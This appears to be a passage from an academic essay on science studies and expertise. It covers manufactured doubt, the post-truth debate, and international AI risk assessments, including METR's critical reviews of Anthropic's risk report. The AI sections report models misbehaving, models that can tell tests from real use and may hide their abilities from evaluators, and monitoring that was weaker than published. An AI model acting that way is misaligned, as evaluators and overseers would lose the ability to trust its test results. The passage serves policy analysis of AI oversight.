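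Betz could reply that the pathologist should report the borderline slides as borderline. That would have helped with dioxin by letting readers compare the results under a strict and a generous count. But a large assessment contains thousands of such choices, and nobody can report them all. Betz's method works best for the few that would change the decision, which sensitivity auditing is meant to find. The method also protects the public better than letting scientists apply their own thresholds silently, because voters can object to a threshold only if they know about it.

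### Do the campaigns refute Sarewitz?

This history supports one part of Sarewitz's argument, that a dispute is more likely to become scientized when one side believes uncertainty will help it. Luntz told his clients in writing to act on that belief.

Sarewitz thought that eliminating deliberate manipulation would make little difference, because there are enough valid facts to support every side. The dispute over second-hand smoke does not fit this argument. Philip Morris paid for an appearance of independent doubt, hid the payments and tried to change the rules of evidence. It would have had little reason to do so if ordinary research had given it a sound case.

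The climate dispute is more mixed. Lahsen (2005), in *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, found that the American campaign against climate policy relied on about ten scientists. Some had excellent credentials, such as Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Germany, Sweden and England each had one or two prominent dissenters. Scientists in all these countries studied the same atmosphere, so an excess of objectivity cannot explain the difference. Lahsen attributed the dissenters' influence largely to money from conservative groups and fossil fuel interests, which gave a small minority wide publicity. The campaigns do not explain all the resistance to climate policy, since coal states had their own reasons to oppose it.

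Lahsen's findings also raise a difficulty for Funtowicz and Ravetz, because a debate open to everyone favours those who can pay to be heard. Lahsen accepted the view that no universal test separates science from pseudoscience, a view common in STS and later blamed for encouraging the doubters. Lahsen still wanted the public to judge sources by practical signs such as peer review. That would have excluded many of the campaigners' claims, but not all, because weak papers sometimes pass review.

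Sarewitz proposed requiring everyone who offers a scientific claim to declare the interests behind it. APCO designed TASSC to avoid such disclosure. The public can read TASSC's launch plan only because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the tobacco companies to release their files.

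## Did science studies help to bring about post-truth politics?

Lahsen's view that no universal test separates science from pseudoscience is common in STS, and critics have accused the field of helping people who reject well-established science. The accusation became more urgent in 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump. Oxford Dictionaries made "post-truth" its word of the year, describing circumstances in which objective facts shape public opinion less than emotion and personal belief. Scholars still debate the accusation, and *Post-truth, Anti-science, and the Science Wars* (2026) asks whether STS needs to redefine its agenda.

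The accusers make three claims of different strengths:

1. Constructivist ideas caused the public to distrust science.
2. Constructivists supplied arguments to people who already opposed particular scientific findings.
3. Constructivism left scholars unable to say why anyone should believe the scientists.

A few documented borrowers would be enough to prove that the field supplied arguments, but not that it changed what the public thinks.

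### Symmetry and the science wars

Critics most often blame symmetry, an idea the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor proposed in 1976. Sociologists had mostly used social causes, such as a scientist's politics or religion, to explain false theories, and evidence to explain true ones. Bloor wanted them to explain both with the same types of cause.

Harry Collins's early work on gravitational waves illustrates this. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting these ripples in space. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, but their detectors differed from his, so his supporters could always say they were not good enough. Physicists needed working detectors to find out whether there were any waves to detect, but to know which detectors worked, they had to know whether there were waves. Collins studied how they got out of this circle, including whose work they trusted and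 why, and he asked the same questions about Weber's supporters and critics. He did not claim that Weber was right, and he accepted the result when much larger detectors picked up gravitational waves in 2015.

Michael Lynch (2017), in *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, emphasises that an analyst who sets a belief aside while explaining how people came to hold it can still believe it. Saying that a controversy could have ended differently does not mean that the losers were right.

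Many natural scientists thought constructivists were saying something much more radical. In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, arguing that physical reality is at bottom a social and linguistic construct. It appeared in a special issue on the "science wars", and Sokal then revealed that he had written it as deliberate nonsense. He had shown that these editors would publish bad physics that suited their outlook. But *Social Text* was not an STS journal and did not use outside reviewers, so the hoax is weak evidence about the quality of research in STS.

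Sokal also invited anyone who thought the laws of physics were mere social conventions to try breaking them from his 21st-floor window. The geographer Demeritt (2006), in *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, replies that Sokal confused several things that people might mean by "construction":

- the construction of social reality, such as conventions about gender;
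- the construction of scientific institutions, such as physics as a separate discipline;
- the construction of knowledge, including how certain beliefs about gravity came to count as laws;
- the construction of physical objects, so that gravity is real only because people believe in it.

The window argument works only against someone who believes that people construct physical objects. Most STS research is about institutions and knowledge, but some authors gave readers reason to think that it made this stronger claim. In 1998 the French sociologist Bruno Latour denied that the pharaoh Ramses II could have died of tuberculosis, arguing that nobody had discovered the bacillus until 1882.

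### What Latour regretted

Latour insisted that he was not attacking reality. *Truth on Fire* (Jaquiss, 2023) retells his story of answering "But of course!" when a friend nervously asked whether he believed in reality.

In his 2004 essay "Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?", Latour quoted Frank Luntz's advice to emphasise the lack of scientific certainty about global warming, and admitted that he too had spent years drawing attention to uncertainty in science. He wrote that extremists were now using "the same argument of social construction to destroy hard won evidence", and asked whether he had been wrong to help invent science studies.

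Latour's essay is a striking confession, but it is weak evidence that science studies helped to bring about post-truth politics. Luntz could see that voters' doubts were useful without a theory of how scientists construct facts, and Latour did not show that Luntz had one.

Latour also retracted less than readers often suppose. He still thought that his account of how scientists establish facts was correct. In his view, critics had gone wrong by moving away from facts instead of closely studying the instruments, people and institutions that keep each fact in place. In a later interview, which Jaquiss quotes, he said that nothing in the 1990s deserved to be called a war, but "We are indeed at war" now. He wanted to help scientists regain some of their authority because, as a constructivist, he thought that a fact survives in public only while people trust the institutions that support it. This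 argument fits what happened to climate researchers, whose evidence did not protect them, but it explains why people believe a fact better than it explains why they should.

### The 2017 exchange

In December 2016 Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, described post-truth as the symmetry principle applied to everything, and urged STS to claim it. Sismondo (2017) rejected this proposal in *Post-truth?*, an editorial in *Social Studies of Science*. He argued that when STS scholars say scientific knowledge "could be otherwise", they very rarely mean that it could *easily* be otherwise. Their case studies show how much equipment, effort and checking it takes to establish a fact, which a Twitter account cannot replace. He conceded that STS makes a post-truth era seem more possible than most people would imagine, because it shows that facts depend on institutions that could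 be disrupted.

Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics?*, thought this rewrote the field's history. They pointed out that propaganda takes hard work too, as Joseph Goebbels demonstrated. According to STS, the work that goes into a scientific fact is partly political, which makes science harder to distinguish from politics. They thought this had opened the subject to every kind of politics, including right-wing populism. They concluded that the field's views were consistent with post-truth much of the time, whatever its members intended and whatever effect those views had.

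Being consistent with post-truth is a weak criticism of science studies, because a good theory of how people come to believe things should also cover successful lies. But Collins and colleagues also asked why, if science is just another form of politics, STS scholars are horrified to learn that oil companies pay scientists to fake a controversy. They answered that these scholars already have an idea of what good science looks like, and should say so.

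Michael Lynch called it "the height of hubris" to suggest that STS had given rise to the methods people use to manufacture controversies. He also noted that many of the disputed statements were about ordinary matters, such as the size of the crowd at Trump's inauguration, for which anyone could compare the photographs.

Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, rejected the term "post-truth" because "post" implies an earlier age in which truth guided politics. They traced American fights over official facts back at least to the New Deal of the 1930s, when expert agencies multiplied and businesses worried about the agencies' power. A 1946 law let courts review the agencies' decisions, and groups of every political persuasion used it to challenge the facts behind those decisions. Jasanoff and Simmet wanted governments to explain who produced a public fact, whose concerns it answered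 and what chance people had to contest it. Such explanations would help in a dispute over a pollution limit, where values affect what officials measure, but would help less against a politician who lies.

Fuller welcomed the accusation. In the EASST Review (2017), the magazine of a European STS association, he called post-truth the "offspring" that the field keeps trying to disown. He listed four ideas that he thought STS had spread, if not invented:

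- researchers' actual conduct is always open to several interpretations, and science is what results once a paper is published;
- a scientific truth is an accident of history that institutions maintain until someone overturns it;
- consensus does not arise naturally, so people have to manufacture and maintain it;
- power determines who counts as competent or expert.

Fuller argued that creationists and climate sceptics independently corroborate the ideas of science studies when they use them effectively. This is a poor argument. If a defence lawyer wins a case by saying that witnesses often misremember, the verdict shows that the point persuaded the jury, but psychologists still have to test whether it is true.

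### An expert witness for intelligent design

Fuller had already used such ideas in court. In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, decided that biology students should hear a short statement that described Darwin's theory as "not a fact" and presented intelligent design as an alternative. Intelligent design is the claim that living things show signs of a designer. Parents sued, arguing that the board was promoting religion, and Fuller testified for the board in October 2005.

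According to the court's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2005), he said that intelligent design was science and not religion. Describing his books, he said that people constantly negotiate the boundary between science and non-science, and that a "self-perpetuating elite" tends to govern science. ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Scientific Revolution 101* (2005), a blog post from the parents' side, reported that he also proposed affirmative action within science.

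Fuller did not claim that intelligent design was true. Under cross-examination that afternoon, which appears in Talk.Origins Archive's *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, he acknowledged that he thought evolution the better explanation "at the moment". He wanted a rival theory to have time to develop because he thought it was bad for science when nobody had to defend a theory. But the board did not allow teachers to discuss intelligent design or students to ask about it, and Fuller had admitted before the trial that this defeated the purpose. He had also agreed that the intelligent design movement aspired to change the ground rules of science.

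Judge John E. Jones III used that admission against the board when he ruled that intelligent design was not science. He also found that intelligent design allowed supernatural causes, wrongly treated gaps in evolutionary theory as evidence for design, and made criticisms of evolution that scientists had refuted. Fuller later complained that the judgment relied on the brute fact that most evolutionists reject intelligent design, but his complaint leaves out these other findings.

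The Dover case is therefore a clear example of someone using ideas from STS to defend a challenge to established science. But the board had adopted its policy before Fuller became involved, and some members had defended it in openly religious terms. Fuller gave the board an unsuccessful academic argument for a policy it already wanted.

### Did anyone else use the arguments?

In a 2018 book the philosopher Lee McIntyre looked for other people who had borrowed postmodernist ideas. Phillip Johnson, the law professor who founded the intelligent design movement, had said he was a postmodernist with a different target. Mike Cernovich, a pro-Trump internet activist, told a journalist in 2016 that he had read postmodernist theory in college. Both remarks are about postmodernism in general rather than science studies, and the writer Cernovich named was a psychoanalyst. Pellizzoni (2019), in *Innocent,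 Guilty or Reluctant Midwife?*, calls McIntyre's account of "right-wing postmodernism" debatable.

STS has had some documented influence on American law, but that influence has not always benefited industry. In 1993 the Supreme Court considered when judges should admit scientific testimony, in a case about whether a drug had caused birth defects. The drug's manufacturer wanted to exclude evidence that had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The court declined to require publication, and cited a book by Jasanoff to support the point that publication does not guarantee reliability.

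The tobacco industry did not need constructivism to exploit scientific doubt either. Brown & Williamson's memo about doubt dates from 1969, seven years before Bloor's book. The company's strategists could see from ordinary experience that an unresolved question helps the defendant.

Opponents of climate policy mostly claimed to be defending objective science. Demeritt's main example is a 2003 speech in which Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma suggested that man-made global warming might be the greatest hoax ever perpetrated on Americans. He also demanded decisions based on "sound science" and complained that emotion was displacing "facts based on objective science". That year the Competitive Enterprise Institute challenged a federal climate assessment, arguing that scientists must verify hypotheses with observed data before anyone can call them facts. As Demeritt says, this standard leaves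 no room for the interpretation and judgement that STS scholars find throughout scientific work.

Inhofe's reasoning was asymmetrical, because he explained other people's belief in global warming by money and politics but his own disbelief by the facts. Bloor had wanted sociologists to stop reasoning this way. Sceptical bloggers likewise attacked post-normal science for denying truth, and Trump's 2025 order on research demanded a "gold standard".

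Surveys are also hard to reconcile with the idea that constructivists turned the public against science. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat found that American conservatives trusted science more than liberals and moderates did in 1974, but less by 2010. Trust among liberals and moderates stayed roughly level. If university courses in constructivism had been responsible, one would expect trust to have fallen most among the liberals who were most sympathetic to them. In a 2016 British poll that Jasanoff and Simmet cite, 85 per cent of people wanted politicians to consult professionals and experts on difficult decisions.

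Ideas can spread without being cited, so this does not rule out all influence. But nobody has traced a path from STS to mass distrust, and other causes better explain the industry campaigns and conservatives' declining trust. Constructivists therefore probably did not cause the distrust. They did supply a few arguments, most clearly at the Dover trial, but opponents of regulation had many of their own.

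### Experts on the wrong questions

Rayner and Sarewitz's *Policy Making in the Post-Truth World* puts more of the blame on experts. It observes that people who supposedly reject expertise still trust pilots, surgeons and plumbers. These experts act directly on a problem and learn from the results, and everyone can see whether the plane lands. But an expert who advises a government on nuclear power may never find out whether the advice was good, because the consequences are slow and ambiguous. Rayner and Sarewitz say such experts wield their expertise "with impunity".

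Rayner and Sarewitz call this "inappropriate expertise" and connect it to Weinberg's trans-scientific questions, which scientists can state but not answer. They argue that more research does not help, because experts interpret it through different assumptions about nature. The ecologist C. S. Holling found that foresters with the same information managed insects and fires in different ways. Some assumed that a forest recovers from almost anything, some that a slight disturbance could ruin it, and others that managers had to monitor disturbances to keep them within limits. Rayner and Sarewitz think that science cannot determine which assumption is the best basis for policy.

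Their comparison explains why distrust is selective. It works less well for vaccines, since researchers have tested many of them in large trials and monitored the results for decades. Parents cannot see the measles their child did not catch, so visible success may matter more for public trust than real accountability. The explanation also fits evolution poorly, because biologists who teach that species share ancestors are not claiming authority over a policy, and many Americans rejected the idea long before governments began asking scientists to settle environmental disputes.

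Some experts do claim too much. Ministers told Cumbrian farmers that a ban would last three weeks, and the Department of Energy was sure for years that very little water flowed through Yucca Mountain. Mistakes like these give people a reason to doubt the next official forecast, but not to doubt that carbon dioxide warms the planet, which physicists can check in many independent ways.

### Could the field answer its opponents?

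Sokal's objection in 1996 was political as well as philosophical. He was on the left and thought that theories about the social construction of reality would weaken the left's ability to criticise the powerful. *Science Studies and its Mea Culpas* finds no causal link between STS and post-truth politics but endorses Sokal's warning.

Symmetry does create a difficulty here, because a sociologist who follows it strictly cannot say that Philip Morris's consultants reached their conclusions because of money while the EPA's scientists followed the evidence. In *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?*, William Lynch (2022) argues that scholars used the principle to exclude the critique of ideology from the field. In *The Responsibilities and Obligations of STS in a Moment of Post-Truth Demagoguery*, Hoffman (2018) describes the awkward position of colleagues who had to defend the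 legitimacy of science while remaining sceptical about it.

In his editorial, Sismondo called science studies' debates about the nature of expertise "oddly irrelevant" when voters were rejecting experts altogether. One response he described was a project in Toronto to save government environmental data that might become unavailable. The project was useful, but it did not explain why people should believe the data.

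Other scholars did find answers, among them Martin Weinel, one of Collins's co-authors. He studied a dispute over AZT, a drug that reduces the chance of a mother passing HIV to her baby. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki told South Africa's parliament that a large scientific literature showed the drug was dangerous, and his government delayed providing it. Weinel argued that this was a counterfeit controversy, because specialists were no longer seriously debating whether the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. A sociologist could establish this from how specialists treated the papers Mbeki relied on, without judging the chemistry.

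This method shows what specialists agree on, though they can agree and still be wrong. A critic can also answer a specific claim directly. One supporter of intelligent design had argued that blood clotting could not have evolved step by step because it fails if any part is missing. At Dover, a biologist replied that whales and dolphins lack one of the parts and their blood still clots. People can follow that argument without a general definition of science, and a believer in symmetry can use it too.

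The accusation that constructivism left scholars without an answer is therefore the most justified of the three, but it applies to the way many of them practised symmetry, not to all of the field's findings. Scholars could study how a consensus formed and also say whether the evidence for it was good, but many were slow to do the latter. A quicker answer would probably not have changed many votes, since even a clear message about the scientific consensus on climate change has had little effect on what people want governments to do.

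## Do expert assessments of AI risk follow the linear model?

Since 2023, governments have set up two international assessments of what scientists know about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Both give governments a shared body of evidence and leave policy choices to them, much as in the linear model. But both also warn that strong evidence may come too late to be useful, a problem the linear model does not account for.

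### Two assessments

One expert assessment of AI risk grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union backed a British plan for a report on the state of the science. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can perform many different tasks.

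The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

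| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under Bengio, with over 100 experts contributing | 40 members from all regions, serving in a personal capacity |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers, who gave "technical feedback only" | The General Assembly appointed the members, but governments do not approve the text |
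| Disagreement | The writers use reviewers' comments where they think it appropriate, and describe open disputes | The text reflects a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point |
| Policy | No specific recommendations | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" |

The advisers to the safety report have much less power than the delegates who approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. When the Irish adviser found the tone of the 2024 interim version "excessively negative", the result was a brief published dissent (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*). The United States backed the first full edition, published in January 2025, but Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the second. China nominated an adviser to the 2026 edition, but the United States does not appear in the list of advisers.

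The two assessments have separate mandates but are not fully independent of each other. Besides Bengio, they share Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who are members of the UN panel and were senior advisers on the safety report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common.

The UN panel does not always keep to its rule about policy either. For example, it writes that "Proactive investment is needed" when discussing the languages and cultures that AI systems serve badly.

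### A shared evidence base

Neither assessment makes the linear model's boldest claim, that agreement on the facts will bring agreement on what to do. Pouget and colleagues, who wrote while the UN was still planning its panel, took the more careful view that shared scientific understanding does not guarantee cooperation between countries but has been a precondition for progress on problems such as climate change. The ozone negotiations fit this view fairly well.

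The officials who presented the UN report came closer to the linear model. At the launch, António Guterres, the secretary-general, said, "The science is here," and he told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). A few months earlier, he had said in a speech that policy "cannot be built on guesswork" (quoted in Common Dreams). He also said in a press release that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand" (United Nations, 2026). But governments have often regulated what they did not fully understand, as when they signed the Montreal Protocol.

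In Geneva, within a week of the launch, Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. A red line marks something that nobody should be allowed to build or do, whatever the benefits. The panel's evidence can help people decide where to draw one, but they also have to decide which harms they refuse to risk.

The UN panel hopes that its scientific character will make its findings "resilient to political cycles". The safety report's history is discouraging. Experts wrote most of the first edition while Joe Biden was president. A year into Donald Trump's second term, the United States was no longer a backer, even though the report had the same chair and still recommended no policies.

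### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the main difficulty facing policymakers the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but researchers need time to find out how the systems affect people. If officials act early, they may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures that are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious dangers. The UN panel puts more weight on the risk of waiting, and says the evidence might come too late to inform the decisions it is needed for.

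This departs from the linear model, in which waiting for better science does no harm, and goes further than the usual argument against delay. A short study of a pesticide can be worth waiting for because farmers will still be spraying the same chemical when the results arrive, but AI companies may replace a model several times before anyone finishes a long study of it. According to the UN panel, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

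The safety report shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In September 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, had slowed part of their training after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Some researchers and industry leaders now thought the danger urgent enough to justify slowing AI development. A minister who relied on the safety report seven months after it came out would have been misinformed about the current risk, though the report may have been right when it was published.

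The evidence dilemma still rests on the linear model's assumption that governments mainly lack evidence. But someone also has to decide which mistake would be worse, which is the problem of inductive risk. Both assessments describe the two mistakes but not how to weigh them, which would be hard to do without recommending a policy. An explainer by UN News (2026) says that policymakers need reliable scientific data "before introducing regulations". That wording leaves out the dilemma because it makes evidence a condition for acting at all.

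The linear model reserves decisions about acceptable risk for politicians, but AI companies are already making them. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They were sensible not to wait for proof of harm. But the UN panel points out that developers decide for themselves how much evidence is enough, without standard tests or outside verification.

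Some regulations also ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The European Union, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. If the rule proves useless, legislators can repeal it with little harm done, and if it works, they will know more when they consider stricter measures. In such cases the policy comes before the science. The UN panel discusses incident reporting among several responses, including better tests and research into how models work internally, and concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable".

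### Definitions and responsibility

Jasanoff's idea of co-production suggests asking what the categories in an assessment do, as well as whether its findings are true. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the panel's definition of AI with three earlier ones from the OECD and the EU. The wording has changed in two places that matter for responsibility:

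| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | How it comes to be autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | They are "human-defined" | Systems "are designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | They are "explicit or implicit" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | They are "explicit or implicit" | A system "is designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
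| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems act "with varying degrees of autonomy" |

The UN panel also says that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and that they learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio thinks this wording makes software sound like a person and draws attention away from the people who build it. On this view, the panel took a political position while trying to be neutral.

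There is a technical case for part of the change. A company trains a model on examples instead of writing out the model's goals, so the model may pursue something nobody specified. Calling that goal "human-defined" would be misleading. But people designed every system on the market, and the EU's legislators were willing to say so.

Elsewhere in its report, the panel clearly holds people responsible. Salvaggio quotes its statement, in a passage on targeting and amplification, that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". The panel also writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". A definition does not have to settle liability either, since a law can define a car without mentioning manufacturers and still hold them liable for faulty brakes. Salvaggio's objection matters most if legislators copy the panel's definition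 without the rest of its report. That is a reasonable worry, since the EU took much of its wording from the OECD.

The safety report's categories more directly affect who seems responsible. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The user seems responsible for malicious use and the product for a malfunction, but nobody in particular seems responsible for a systemic risk such as widespread job losses. The report classes sexual images made without a person's consent as malicious use, which suggests prosecuting whoever made them. A regulator who started from design decisions would also ask why a company had released a tool that made such images so easily.

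The safety report uses "systemic risk" to mean the effects of widespread AI use across society, whereas the EU's AI Act uses it to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The Act places extra legal duties on companies that provide models with such risks.

Choosing the scope of a report has similar effects. The 2025 edition of the safety report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they say other bodies, including the UN panel, should deal with broader concerns. A minister who reads only the safety report will learn about biological weapons but not about biased hiring software. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a narrow scope can imply a ranking of global priorities and may frustrate countries that worry more about missing the technology's benefits.

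### Who can check a developer's evidence?

In Cumbria, the farmers were outsiders who knew things that government scientists did not. With advanced AI, most scientists are outsiders too. According to the UN panel, private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted to extend peer review beyond specialists, but even specialists often cannot review advanced AI models.

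A recent case involves Anthropic and METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It concludes that the risk is low and supports this with eight claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. Claude may well find mistakes in the argument, but it is hardly an independent check on its own safety.

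Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

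Anthropic and METR roughly agreed that the risk was low, but for different reasons. In the terms of NUSAP, they roughly agreed on the number but not on its pedigree. A summary that reported only "low risk" would omit this difference, which matters more than the shared conclusion. Two inspectors may similarly agree that a bridge is safe, one because the steel is strong and the other because no heavy lorries use it yet. If the second inspector is right, the bridge will become dangerous as traffic grows.

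Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the document. It included examples, withheld from the public version, that led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside scientist with only the published text would therefore have been too optimistic. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and METR's staff saw much more internal data than before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers. METR disclosed this and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's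 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk in July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers who want to judge that for themselves cannot see most of the evidence.

METR's own independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No". It points out that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access, and that METR itself reports strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Professional rules would stop an accountant with such ties from auditing a client. The ties did not silence METR, whose reviews were critical of Anthropic. But METR has to be invited, unlike a regulator, which could demand the data.

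Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a partial remedy before these reviews appeared. Cotra thinks the science of losing control over AI is too young for outsiders simply to verify companies' claims, because the claims are too vague and nobody has settled how to measure the risk. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible instead, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators. Scientists outside the industry would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from fast progress than those inside it, so they might balance safety and speed differently. Anthropic's redactions show that current practice is far from this openness.

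In a pilot study of ten published papers, Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found that nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing an independent check could be as high as 28 per cent.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research. Researchers would have to document their evidence well enough for independent reviewers, funders, oversight bodies and affected communities to inspect and challenge it. The code would set four levels of disclosure, so that some information could stay confidential if publishing it would be dangerous or commercially harmful. It would also require stronger evidence where a failure would be worse, which is close to Rudner's principle.

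The code would make research easier to audit, but it would not certify that any system is safe, because no finite set of tests could show that. Weinberg had made the same point about environmental hazards. Some AI models, unlike the mice in his example, can tell a test from ordinary use, which makes a good result harder to trust.

Affected communities may know things that companies and evaluators miss. The UN panel notes that safeguards may not fit local habits, and that a scam in East Africa might involve mobile money and a local language. A fraud investigator at a Kenyan phone company would know how such scams work, but could not tell whether a model was hiding its abilities from testers. Detecting that requires specialists with access to the model, so wider participation cannot replace access for scientists.

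### What is a common baseline worth?

According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs of the UN panel see their report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. Such a baseline is useful even if it does not settle policy. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and says that most countries lack the expertise to assess the leading models. Delegates from these countries can use the report to question what a company or a more powerful government tells them, much as Agarwal and Narain questioned the emissions ranking.

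Stephen Clare, one of the safety report's lead writers, told China Daily that policymakers should prioritize understanding the situation better, whatever their policy views. That is good advice as long as they do not treat it as a reason to postpone every decision.

Keeping out of policy may also protect the authors. If the UN panel recommended banning certain models, companies that sold them would have a stronger reason to attack its science. Beck's account of the backlash against the IPCC is consistent with this.

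In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke describes a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments are more likely to accept an assessment that responds to their priorities and circumstances, and scientists who work in complete isolation from governments can produce findings that are irrelevant to policymakers. But too much government involvement damages credibility, because the findings are credible only if the scientists can report evidence that governments dislike.

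Oweke thinks the UN panel departs from the IPCC in ways that affect this balance. The panel reports every year, whereas the IPCC takes six or seven, so reviewers have less time to find mistakes. It can also publish short briefs that receive less scrutiny. The IPCC's member governments decide its procedures, but the resolution that created the UN panel did not specify how its procedures would be decided. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, and richer countries strongly opposed this. Almost everyone agreed on keeping large technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so is not a neutral observer, but the list of members is public.

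In 2024 Pouget and colleagues recommended two assessments, a UN one that would involve governments closely, as the IPCC does, and a faster report by independent scientists on the most advanced systems. Instead, governments ended up with two assessments led by scientists. The writers do not have to bargain with delegates, but no government has formally accepted what they wrote. A government that has approved an IPCC summary cannot easily disown it afterwards, whereas the United States could decline to back the 2026 safety report without saying which findings it disputed.

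## Would more evidence settle disputes about AI risk?

A government that wanted to dismiss an assessment of AI risk and one that wanted to halt the technology could both easily find respectable experts to cite. Sarewitz's "excess of objectivity" would explain this if each side had built a sound case from different valid facts. Forecasts of when AI will surpass people at intellectual work are a good test of this explanation, because forecasters who follow much of the same evidence give dates decades apart.

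### 2027 or 2050?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

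In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that works on forecasts, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Their milestone requires more ability than the institute's, although the institute's also includes a limit on cost. They still expected theirs about two decades sooner.

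Timing explains part of the gap. The survey closed in May, before METR's November report on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues relied on most. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model had given such a large effect by November less than a 4 per cent chance. But the disagreement is older than the report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had already given even odds that before 2029 a company would prefer automated researchers to a team of the world's best human ones.

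Both groups had also used the same measurement, METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The institute's median expert expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, but did not expect AGI for another 20 years. The AI Futures Project first used time horizons to forecast when AI could replace a company's programmers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace those programmers, or whether any would be long enough. People also disagree about how fast the trend will steepen, so the same curve is compatible with both groups' dates.

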